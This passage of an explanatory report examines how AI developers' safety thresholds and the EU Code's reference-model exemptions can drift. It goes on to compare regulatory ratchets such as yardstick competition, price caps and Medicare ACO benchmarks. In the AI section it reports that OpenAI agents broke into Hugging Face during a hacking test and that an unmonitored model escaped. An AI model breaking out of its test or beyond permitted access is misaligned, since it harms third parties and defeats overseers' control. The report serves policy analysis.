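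There is also some evidence of safeguards becoming stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards during training than before, the Free Press Journal reported. This followed a security breach by one of its models and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level. One company's response to an emergency does not establish a long-term trend, but it shows that safeguards can tighten without a common standard.

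As in the simulated drug trials, chained comparison does the most harm when new candidates tend to be worse than their predecessors. New AI models are usually more capable than earlier ones, so the danger they would pose without safeguards tends to increase with each release. Whether the risk that remains with safeguards also increases depends on whether those safeguards improve as fast as capabilities.

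### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the European Union

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, was published in final form in July 2025. It reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

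To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk. The developer must foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make the model materially more dangerous. It must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.

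The developer then does not have to arrange for independent experts to evaluate the model for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access after release to monitor the risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to send the AI Office the updated report otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. The developer must still assess the risks itself, decide whether they are acceptable, and report to the AI Office when it releases the model.

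A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. Its developer must have found its risks acceptable, the AI Office must have received a report on it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company making the comparison also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. The Code assumes that a company has this knowledge of its own models and of any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will therefore rarely qualify.

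However, a model released before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without having completed this assessment. This exception may admit a model whose risks nobody has properly examined, but it does not create a moving baseline, because no later models can use it. The newest models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, so few of them could qualify by comparison with these older models.

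The rule largely prevents this chain of comparisons, but the text leaves a possible gap. Suppose independent experts evaluate model A, and model B is then exempt because it is similar to A. The Code does not expressly forbid the developer from using B as the reference for model C. If the developer did this repeatedly, small increases in capability could accumulate without any outside evaluation after A.

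Another passage supports a stricter reading. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. This wording suggests that B has not undergone the full assessment and so cannot serve as a reference for C. Even on the looser reading, C would have to meet the criteria for acceptable risk, though the developer sets these itself. A developer that accepted no more than an 8% chance of a successful attack could not approve a model at 9% just because the last one was at 8%.

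The Code is more permissive about security, meaning protection against theft or unauthorised access. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would usually gain little by stealing the weaker model when a stronger one is free to download, although a model that is weaker overall could still be better at a particular dangerous task.

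Williams and colleagues think this exemption allows comparing security risks with those of open-weight models, but are less sure whether the Code allows comparisons with competitors for safety risks. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. Unlike a safe reference model, the open-weight model need not have passed any assessment. The exemption also has no fixed limit, so a single powerful open-weight release could end the security commitment for every weaker model on the market.

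## How AI developers have rewritten their own safety thresholds

AI developers write their own capability thresholds and can change them at any time, so a threshold may not remain a fixed baseline. Critics suspect that developers relax their thresholds when a new model comes close to reaching them. A developer can do this by raising the level of ability that counts as dangerous, changing how it judges whether a model has reached that level, or requiring weaker safeguards for models that have.

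Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic applied ASL-2 to its early models. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against model theft and against the use of models to make weapons. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

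| Date and document | Old rule | New rule | Direction | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without human help needs ASL-3 safeguards | Such a model needs further tests | Looser | None reported at the threshold |
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | Looser | None reported at the threshold |
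| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | No threshold for speeding up AI research | New threshold | Stricter | None reported at the threshold |
| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Define the next level's tests before building a model at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Looser | Claude Opus 4, two months before release |
| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | No separate threshold for helping state weapons programmes | New threshold | Stricter | Claude Opus 4, two months before release |
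| April 2025, OpenAI 2 | The framework covers persuasion | Usage rules cover persuasion | Looser | GPT-4o, rated "medium" |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security leaves out only one narrow group of insiders | It leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Looser | Claude Opus 4, eight days before release |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | New threshold | Stricter | None reported at the threshold |
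| February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Looser | Claude Opus 4.6, hard to rule out for one threshold |
| July 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Unclear whether AI-driven gains count if overall progress is steady | They do not count | Clarified, and looser in that case | Internal models, close to the threshold |
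| August 2026, OpenAI | Weaker monitoring during training | Tougher standards during training | Stricter | Astra, possibly at the "Critical" level |

### Rules that changed after a year of use

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls in its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) reports that its latest tests at the time had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy doubled the testing interval to six months. A three-day delay alone does not justify adding three months, but the company argued that frequent deadlines had made its teams rush when they should have been improving their methods.

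Anthropic had also promised to keep a sixfold margin of scale between tested models and dangerous ones, but it had not designed its tests in one area to show this. It dropped the figure because it could not yet predict a model's abilities that precisely. Testers had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In that case, the company kept the requirement and began to track such gaps. The remaining shortfall concerned an ambiguous rule about replacing test tasks, which the new version clarified.

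The same revision downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves. Anthropic said it had chosen this trigger while still working out the real threats, and that it no longer thought such abilities, at the level first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards. It reported no model at a dangerous threshold, so these changes are hard to explain as a response to a model nearing one.

### The weeks before Claude Opus 4

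In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it withdrew the commitment to specify the next level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

For *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Obsolete asked the company about the missing definition. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching that level. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but its public summary mentioned only the new commitment.

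On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasoning in its changelog. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on every kind of question, than through theft by an employee. Few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic thought these employees added little to the risk.

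This argument may well be right, but it did not rely on any new discovery, and Anthropic could have made it in October 2024. The timing suggests that preparing to meet the standard prompted the change. Perhaps the company could not meet the old version, or nobody had examined the footnote closely until they had to comply with it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to wait. Anthropic removed this pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

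Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy keeps two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Otherwise, it promises to publish safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not commit to doing so.

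Anthropic described a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

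Anthropic's (2026) announcement also refers to lessons from more than two years of experience. Zvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises the company's own view that the policy had led it to build ASL-3 safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. Anthropic also acknowledged that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly.

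When Anthropic rewrote its thresholds, one of its models was close to an old one, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research. Its threshold for automated research requires either replacing the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerating AI progress.

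Anthropic had already acted as if the old threshold might be met, which makes that sequence look less suspicious. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to explain how it was dealing with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on this risk for Claude Opus 4.6 without first concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

Independent readers disagreed about the rewrite as a whole. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI values the transparency of the new reports and goals but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company would not keep, but it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

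Zvi also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly, but argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He thinks breaking them will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or favour, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological content. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic still accepts such losses for the sake of safety, but they do not replace a rule that outsiders could hold it to.

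### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

After February 2026, Anthropic twice revised its definition of dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI abilities improve. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace. The July version compares the current pace with both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

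Whether a company has reached a threshold can depend on which past rate of progress is used for comparison. Suppose AI abilities improved by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, then by 15 a year for reasons unrelated to help from AI, and now improve by 25 a year because AI is helping. The current rate is 2.5 times the 2018–2024 rate, so it meets a threshold of double that rate. It is only about 1.7 times the fastest rate without AI's help, so it does not meet the July threshold, which uses that comparison.

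In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not met when AI only keeps progress at its usual pace. Suppose AI abilities would improve by only 5 points a year without AI's help, down from the usual 10, and AI restores the pace to 10. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold was meant to detect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating.

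That reason is about what the threshold should measure, but Anthropic was very close to the threshold when it revised the wording. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including the unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that it was 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

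In November, METR published a broader assessment based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the investigation and thought the threshold already looked crossed.

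On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator, in a prospectus for selling shares, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, so a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have waited. A company may want to impress investors in a prospectus, but it must also warn them of risks. Either way, the July wording did not keep Anthropic from declaring the threshold met.

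The consequences of reaching the threshold had changed more than the threshold itself. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards before it could continue. Version 3.4 instead sets out the company's plans, which include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats. The company also plans security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and reports with outside review. Anthropic would have to delay only under the two narrower promises.

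In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic records that it met one of its roadmap goals on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards and compared the system's results with those of outsiders it paid to do the same.

Anthropic was also considering a stricter amendment to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models, according to a filing of 2 November described in the Chinese news report *Anthropic警示* (凤凰网, 2026). The company did not plan to let Claude design and improve such models without effective human supervision, even if this became technically possible.

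### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk in each area was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and monitoring. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) drew attention to what the company had left out.

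OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release under the old framework. The limit the company removed had therefore not yet stopped any model, but it might have stopped a later one.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Flynn, King and Dragan announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The company also extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on regulatory duties, included harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

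In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after a security breach and early signs of Astra's abilities. This is the clearest case of rules becoming stricter as a model reached a threshold. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

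Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI quoted this definition unchanged and wrote that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra met it.

The tougher standards in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) apply to every stage of training, and they immediately delayed some of the company's work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned training run of one kind. Many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met the stricter standard. OpenAI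 tightened these rules only after a serious failure, but it did so when relaxing them would have been commercially convenient.

### Too few documents to measure a drift

The table contains more loosening than tightening, but it cannot establish a rate of drift. Suppose a reader judges that six of the changes came when a model was near a threshold, and that four of those six loosened the rules. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, at least four of the six would still loosen them about a third of the time.

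The changes are not independent either. Anthropic made several of them in the same document, so counting documents gives a different total from counting clauses. Any count also gives a footnote about insiders the same weight as the removal of the pledge to pause. The histories can show that developers loosened particular rules shortly before those rules became burdensome, but not how often developers would do so in general or how far standards would move over the next ten years.

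### Three explanations for the same change

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A new model scores 55%, and the company raises the limit to 60%. It may have changed the rule to fit the result simply because it wanted to release the model. It may have learned from a laboratory trial that people using a model that scored 55% still could not do the dangerous work. Or a competitor may have released an equally capable model without safeguards.

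An outsider who sees only the old limit, the new limit and the date of the change cannot tell these explanations apart. Researchers could learn more by applying both limits to the same models, including older models and those of competitors, and by recording when the company obtained each piece of evidence.

| What the record shows | Fitting the rule to the result | Learning that the threshold was wrong | Responding to competitors |
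|---|---|---|---|
| When the reason appeared | After the company knew the new model's score | When evidence about the danger arrived, whatever the score | When a competitor released or announced a model |
| Effect of the new rule on other models | Few verdicts change except for the model awaiting release | Some verdicts on older models change too, and some may become stricter | The danger rating stays the same, but the required safeguards change |
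| What would reverse the change | Nothing in particular | New evidence about the danger | Stronger safeguards at competing companies |

Correcting safety thresholds can loosen them overall even when every correction is right. Suppose a company has ten thresholds, five of them 10 points too strict and five 10 points too lenient, so that they are right on average. Models reach the strict ones first, and the company investigates and corrects them. It doesn't investigate the lenient ones, because they have never held back a model. The ten thresholds are then 5 points too lenient on average. To prevent this, the company would have to review lenient thresholds as carefully as strict ones.

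The removal of the pledge to pause fits the competitive explanation best. Anthropic cited competition as its reason, and it promised to match its competitors if they all have strong safeguards, which would partly reverse the change. But competition does not explain why the company also dropped the threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic said that judging whether a model had reached this threshold had become too subjective, which is consistent with the threshold measuring the wrong thing or measuring it badly. Applying the old threshold to Anthropic's later models would show whether dropping it made a difference.

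If Anthropic's defences already met the old security standard on 14 May 2025, the company had no need to fit the rule to its results when it changed the standard that month. If they fell short, the argument about insiders could still be correct, but readers would have reason to ask when Anthropic first made it.

The July 2026 revision would be the easiest to test, because METR has already reviewed the figures. A reviewer could apply the February, April and July wordings of the threshold to Anthropic's progress as of 15 July and publish whether each version had been crossed. Outsiders cannot do this, because Anthropic withheld much of the data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were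 commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate too. Publishing only the three verdicts would reveal much less than publishing the data.

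## Targets set from peers, formulas and long commitments

A principal can keep revising a standard without using the agent's own results, for example by using those of comparable agents. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed this for regulated monopolies, such as water companies that each serve one region. The regulator uses the other companies' costs to set the price each company may charge.

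Suppose ten identical water companies each spend 100 per household, and each company's price equals the average cost of the other nine. If one company cuts its cost to 90, its own price stays at 100, so it earns 10 more per household for as long as the saving lasts. The other nine companies' prices each fall by about 1.1. If all ten companies cut their costs to 90, every price falls to 90 and customers receive the whole saving. If the regulator instead set each price from the company's own cost, a company that cut its cost alone would lose its gain at the next review.

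The price still changes from year to year, but the adjustment weight on the company's own result is zero. Each company therefore gains from any measure that saves more than it costs, and Shleifer found that each one cuts costs by the socially efficient amount. He pointed out that Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, already paid hospitals in a very similar way. It pays a set amount for each diagnosis, so a hospital that treats a patient for less keeps the difference.

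### How a travel company used its branches as peers

The travel retailer that Aranda and colleagues studied based each branch's yearly sales target on its peers as well as its own past results. Regional directors set the targets by judgement, after talking to branch managers and comparing branches in the same area. One manager told the researchers that "to talk about targets is to talk mainly about justice", because branches with the same work and resources should face the same demands.

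Aranda and colleagues first estimated the weights on past results alone. The next target rose by 0.96% for each percentage point by which a branch beat its target and fell by 0.33% for each point by which it fell short. When they added a comparison between the branch's last target and average sales in its area, both per employee, the weight on surpluses fell to 0.73 and the weight on shortfalls rose to 0.35. Each point by which the old target exceeded the area's average lowered the new one by 0.51%.

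Suppose three branches all beat their targets by 10%. The first had a target equal to its area's average sales, so its next target rises by 7.3%, apart from general growth. The second had a target 20% below the average, and its next one rises by 17.5%. The third had a target 20% above the average, and its next one falls by 2.9%.

The comparison with peers weakens the ratchet mainly by bringing a raised target back down. If the first branch's extra sales came from a single burst of effort, the branch will miss its new target by about 7% the next year. The shortfall removes 2.6 points of the increase and the comparison removes another 3.7, leaving 1.0. Without the comparison, 4.7 points would remain. If the branch earned a constant bonus for each sale above target, higher targets would later cost it 76% of the extra bonus at an interest rate of 10%. Without the comparison, they would cost it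 162%, so the burst would leave the branch worse off. This calculation treats the average weights as a fixed rule, although the directors had no formula.

IESE Insight, the magazine of one researcher's business school, summarized the study in *The Tao of target setting*, which concludes that relative targets work better than targets based only on individual past performance. The study supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured how supervisors set targets and did not test whether branches worked harder when peers' performance counted for more in their targets.

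### When peers make a poor yardstick

The travel branches were unusually easy to compare because they sold the same products in similar ways, but water companies differ more. If one company serves scattered farms at a cost of 110 and another serves a dense city at 90, a common price of 100 leaves the first with a loss and gives the second a profit it has not earned. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences that the regulator observes. But if the regulator allows a higher price for old pipes, a company that replaces its pipes lowers its own allowed price, so its decisions affect its standard again.

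Companies could also agree to keep their costs high. Suppose a measure that saves 10 per household costs a company 6. If all ten companies adopt it and the regulator doesn't reimburse the 6, their prices fall by 10 and each company ends up 6 worse off. They would all do better if they agreed not to cut costs, but a company that secretly broke the agreement would gain 4. Aranda and colleagues similarly point out that branch managers would all have to coordinate to hold back as a group. This would be easier for a few companies that meet regularly and can see each other's costs than for the managers of hundreds of travel branches.

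Comparison with peers protects a company from events that affect everyone, since a drought that raises all ten companies' costs also raises their prices. It doesn't protect a company from a flood in its own region, and it exposes each company to the luck of the others. If all luck is local and equally variable, a company's profit varies about 5% more when its price follows the costs of nine peers than when its price is fixed. With a single peer, it varies 41% more.

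### Savings that last until the next review

A regulator that has no good peers to compare a company with can instead let the company keep its savings for several years. Under price-cap regulation, the regulator limits how fast prices may rise and leaves the limit in place until a scheduled review, often five years later. Britain applied such a cap to British Telecom in 1984, limiting its average price increases to 3 percentage points below inflation. At each review, the regulator examines the company's costs and sets a new path for prices.

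The reward for a lasting saving shrinks as the review approaches. Suppose a company can spend 15 once to save 10 a year, the regulator passes all savings on to customers at a review every five years, and the interest rate is 10%. If the company acts in year 1, it keeps five years of savings, worth 41.7, for a net gain of 26.7. If it acts in year 3, it keeps three years of savings and gains only 12.4. If it waits until just after the review, it gains 26.7, which is worth 20.1 in year 3. A company that has the idea in year 3 therefore gains more by waiting, which delays the benefit to customers.

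If the regulator sets future prices from the last year's costs alone, the company can profit from wasting money, not just from delaying savings. Wasting 1 in that year would raise revenue by 1 in each of the next five years, which is worth 3.8. Averaging costs over all five years reduces the gain to 0.76, less than the 1 wasted. The regulator could also let the company keep each saving for five years from the date it makes it. The idea in year 3 is then worth 26.7 if the company uses it at once, and less if it waits. The Australian Energy Regulator applies a rolling rule of this kind to the operating costs of electricity networks.

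There is some evidence from US health care that agents time their savings around a reset. Cappello (2025), in *Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, found that groups of doctors and hospitals saved about 40% more in years that did not count towards their next spending target. Utilities have a similar incentive, but they have different costs and regulators, so the figure doesn't show how much they delay savings.

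### Trust between boards and bank managers

Supervisors can also weaken the link between results and later targets informally, by leaving part of a good result out of the next target. Bol and Lill studied this at banks that belonged to one cooperative and shared a bonus framework. Each bank had its own board, which chose the manager's performance measures and targets. The researchers focused on profitability, the most common measure.

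When a bank beat its target, boards raised the next one by 60% of the excess if trust was low and 27% if trust was high. A bank that achieved 8% profitability against a 7% target would therefore get a next target of 7.6% with low trust or 7.27% with high trust. Managers with little trust slowed down once they had met their yearly target, but according to Strategic Finance, those with high trust raised their performance to 102% of the previous quarter's level. A bank with 10% profitability in the third quarter would therefore reach 10.2% in the fourth with high trust, but drop to 8.7% with low trust.

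A board with less information has to rely more on trust. Suppose 0.8 points of a one-point surplus came from selling a building and 0.2 from new customers. A board that knows this can raise the target by 0.2 points, but one that doesn't has to ask the manager, who benefits from describing every gain as temporary. The board will believe the manager only if it trusts him, and he will be candid only if he expects the board to use his answer fairly.

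Boards cannot adopt trust as they would adopt a formula. Trust may also be a result of stable targets rather than their cause, since a board that has left targets alone after several good years may have earned its manager's trust by doing so. But using a formula does not in itself prevent ratcheting, because the one at the Chilean drinks company counts every extra sale in full toward the next target.

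### How savings lower Medicare's next benchmark

Medicare's rules for accountable care organisations (ACOs) combine peer comparisons, formulas and multi-year agreements. An ACO is a group of doctors, hospitals or both that takes joint responsibility for the cost and quality of its patients' care. Under the Shared Savings Program, Medicare pays the members their usual fees and compares average spending per patient with a benchmark. If spending is far enough below the benchmark and the ACO meets quality standards, it receives a share of the difference. Under some contracts, it must also repay part of any overspending. The program has 511 ACOs with 12.6 million patients, according to Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026).

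A better result here means lower spending, so target ratcheting lowers the benchmark. Cappello explains that an ACO's first benchmark is based on its spending in the three years before it joined, weighted 60%, 30% and 10% from the latest year to the earliest. At renewal, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, replaces that benchmark with average spending over the last three years of the old agreement. Agreements lasted three years until 2019 and now last five, so spending in the first two years no longer affects the next benchmark.

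Suppose an ACO has a benchmark of $12,000 per patient and lowers its spending to $11,400. Ignoring inflation and any deduction for quality, a 75% share of the savings earns it $450 per patient each year. At renewal, the benchmark falls to $11,400, and the ACO earns nothing for keeping its spending at that level. It would have to cut another $600 per patient to earn $450 again.

CMS recognised this problem in 2022. Wakely's *Medicare Shared Savings Program Proposed Updates* (2022) lists among its concerns that ACOs have to keep beating their own record. CMS then introduced a prior savings adjustment, which adds part of an ACO's past savings back to its new benchmark. According to NAACOS (2024), the ACOs' trade association, the calculation uses average savings per patient in the last three years of the previous agreement. CMS has increased the share it adds back from 50% to 75% for agreements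 that start in 2027 or later.

| Share of past savings given back | New benchmark | Yearly bonus per patient if spending stays at $11,400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11,400 | $0 |
| 50% | $11,700 | $225 |
| 75% | $11,850 | $337.50 |

The adjustment works like a lower λ, because giving back 75% of the savings lowers the next benchmark by only 25% of the gap between the current benchmark and spending. If the ACO keeps its spending at $11,400 and receives no other adjustment, its measured savings are $600 in the first agreement, $450 in the second, $338 in the third and $253 in the fourth. At the old rate of 50%, they would have fallen to $75 by the fourth.

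Timing still matters under the new rule. Suppose the ACO saves an extra $300 per patient in only one year. If it does so in the first two years of the agreement, the next benchmark does not change. If it does so in the last three, average spending over those years falls by $100, and the adjustment restores $75. The next benchmark is then $25 lower for five years, which reduces the ACO's measured savings by $125 in total, with smaller losses in later agreements. The five-year loss would have been $250 at the old rate and $500 without any adjustment, which is more than the original saving.

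### Adding regional spending to the benchmark

CMS also compares ACOs with their regions. The new benchmark is partly the ACO's own past spending and partly the regional average for patients of similar health:

new benchmark = (1 − w) × own past spending + w × regional average

With the regional weight w at 35%, an extra dollar of past spending adds only 65 cents to the new benchmark. However, an ACO that already spends less than its region can earn a bonus without changing anything. If it has always spent $11,400 per patient and the regional average is $12,000, its benchmark is $11,610, and it receives 75% of the $210 difference, or $157.50 per patient. With w at 50%, it would receive $225.

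Cappello found that ACOs with an upward regional adjustment had about 70% lower odds of leaving the program than those with a downward one. He interprets this as adverse selection, in which Medicare attracts ACOs whose spending was already low and pays them for savings they did not make. Well-run ACOs might also stay for other reasons, but CMS has a similar concern. It has reduced the adjustment's maximum weight from 50% to 35% for low-spending ACOs on its highest-paying contract, starting with their second agreement.

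A large ACO can also influence its own benchmark. If it treats 40% of a region's patients and saves $600 on each, it lowers the regional average by $240. Wakely reports that this also concerned CMS in 2022. Shleifer's scheme avoids the problem by excluding each firm's own costs when setting its price.

CMS applies only the largest upward adjustment for which an ACO qualifies, and limits the total increase to 5% of national spending per patient. From 2027, this limit will vary with the health of an ACO's patients. CMS is also adding a separate amount, within the same limit, for ACOs that recruit doctors and patients new to such arrangements.

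Cappello proposes that only ACOs that have made savings against their benchmarks should receive an upward regional adjustment, and that these ACOs should be exempt from downward adjustments. In his simulations, this reduces both the ratchet effect and adverse selection.

### A growth rate fixed in advance

Benchmarks also have to rise with medical costs. If CMS raised them only by actual growth in spending, savings by ACOs as a group would slow that growth and lower everyone's benchmark. For agreements starting in 2024 or later, a third of the yearly update therefore comes from a forecast, the Accountable Care Prospective Trend, and the rest from actual growth in national and regional spending.

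Suppose the forecast is 5%, but successful ACOs hold actual growth to 3%. Actual growth alone would raise a $12,000 benchmark by $360, while the mixed update raises it by $440, so ACOs keep some of the benefit of slowing costs. If the forecast is 4% and actual growth is 7%, the benchmark rises by $720 instead of the $840 that actual growth alone would give. An ACO whose spending grew as fast as everyone else's then appears to have overspent by $120 per patient.

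NAACOS claims in *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* (2026) that errors in this direction cost ACOs $187 million in bonuses for 2024, even after CMS reduced the forecast's weight, and could cost them more than $700 million for 2025. NAACOS represents the ACOs that receive the bonuses, so it has an interest in more generous benchmarks. But CMS also considered the risk of error serious enough to change the rule.

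National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026) describes the new limits. For agreements starting in 2027 or later, the forecast is adjusted if necessary so that it is no more than 1 percentage point below actual national growth and no more than 1.5 points above it. In the second example, the 4% forecast would count as 6%, and the apparent overspending would fall from $120 to $40. The lower limit also applies to agreements that began between 2024 and 2026, starting with results for 2025.

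The upper limit removes some of the protection against ratcheting. In the first example, the 5% forecast would count as 4.5%, so the benchmark would rise by $420 instead of $440. The more ACOs slowed national spending, the more often this limit would apply.

### Effects on savings and participation

To measure the ratchet effect, Cappello used records from 2013 to 2022 to compare each ACO's savings in the years that do not count towards the next benchmark with its savings in other years. Savings averaged about 2.3% of the benchmark, and were 0.94 percentage points higher in the first two years of the new five-year agreements. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 points.

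Some ACOs had earlier postponed renewal, which gave them a four-year agreement whose first year did not count. Their savings were about 1.8 points higher in that first year, but they had chosen to postpone while preparing to take on more financial risk, so they may have been improving anyway. The five-year agreements applied more widely, and the result was similar when Cappello left out ACOs that joined after the change and could have planned around it.

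The estimate still has weaknesses. Most of the uncounted years fell between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic disrupted health care. Cappello controlled for changes that affected all ACOs in the same year, but the pandemic did not affect every ACO equally. The reform that lengthened agreements also changed other rules, and a generous benchmark can raise the savings rate even if spending does not fall.

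Cappello also used a model of ACOs' choices to estimate that Medicare would spend $104 less per patient, or about 1%, if ACOs' own spending no longer directly affected their future benchmarks. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how costly it is for ACOs to save, and the paper has not yet appeared in a journal.

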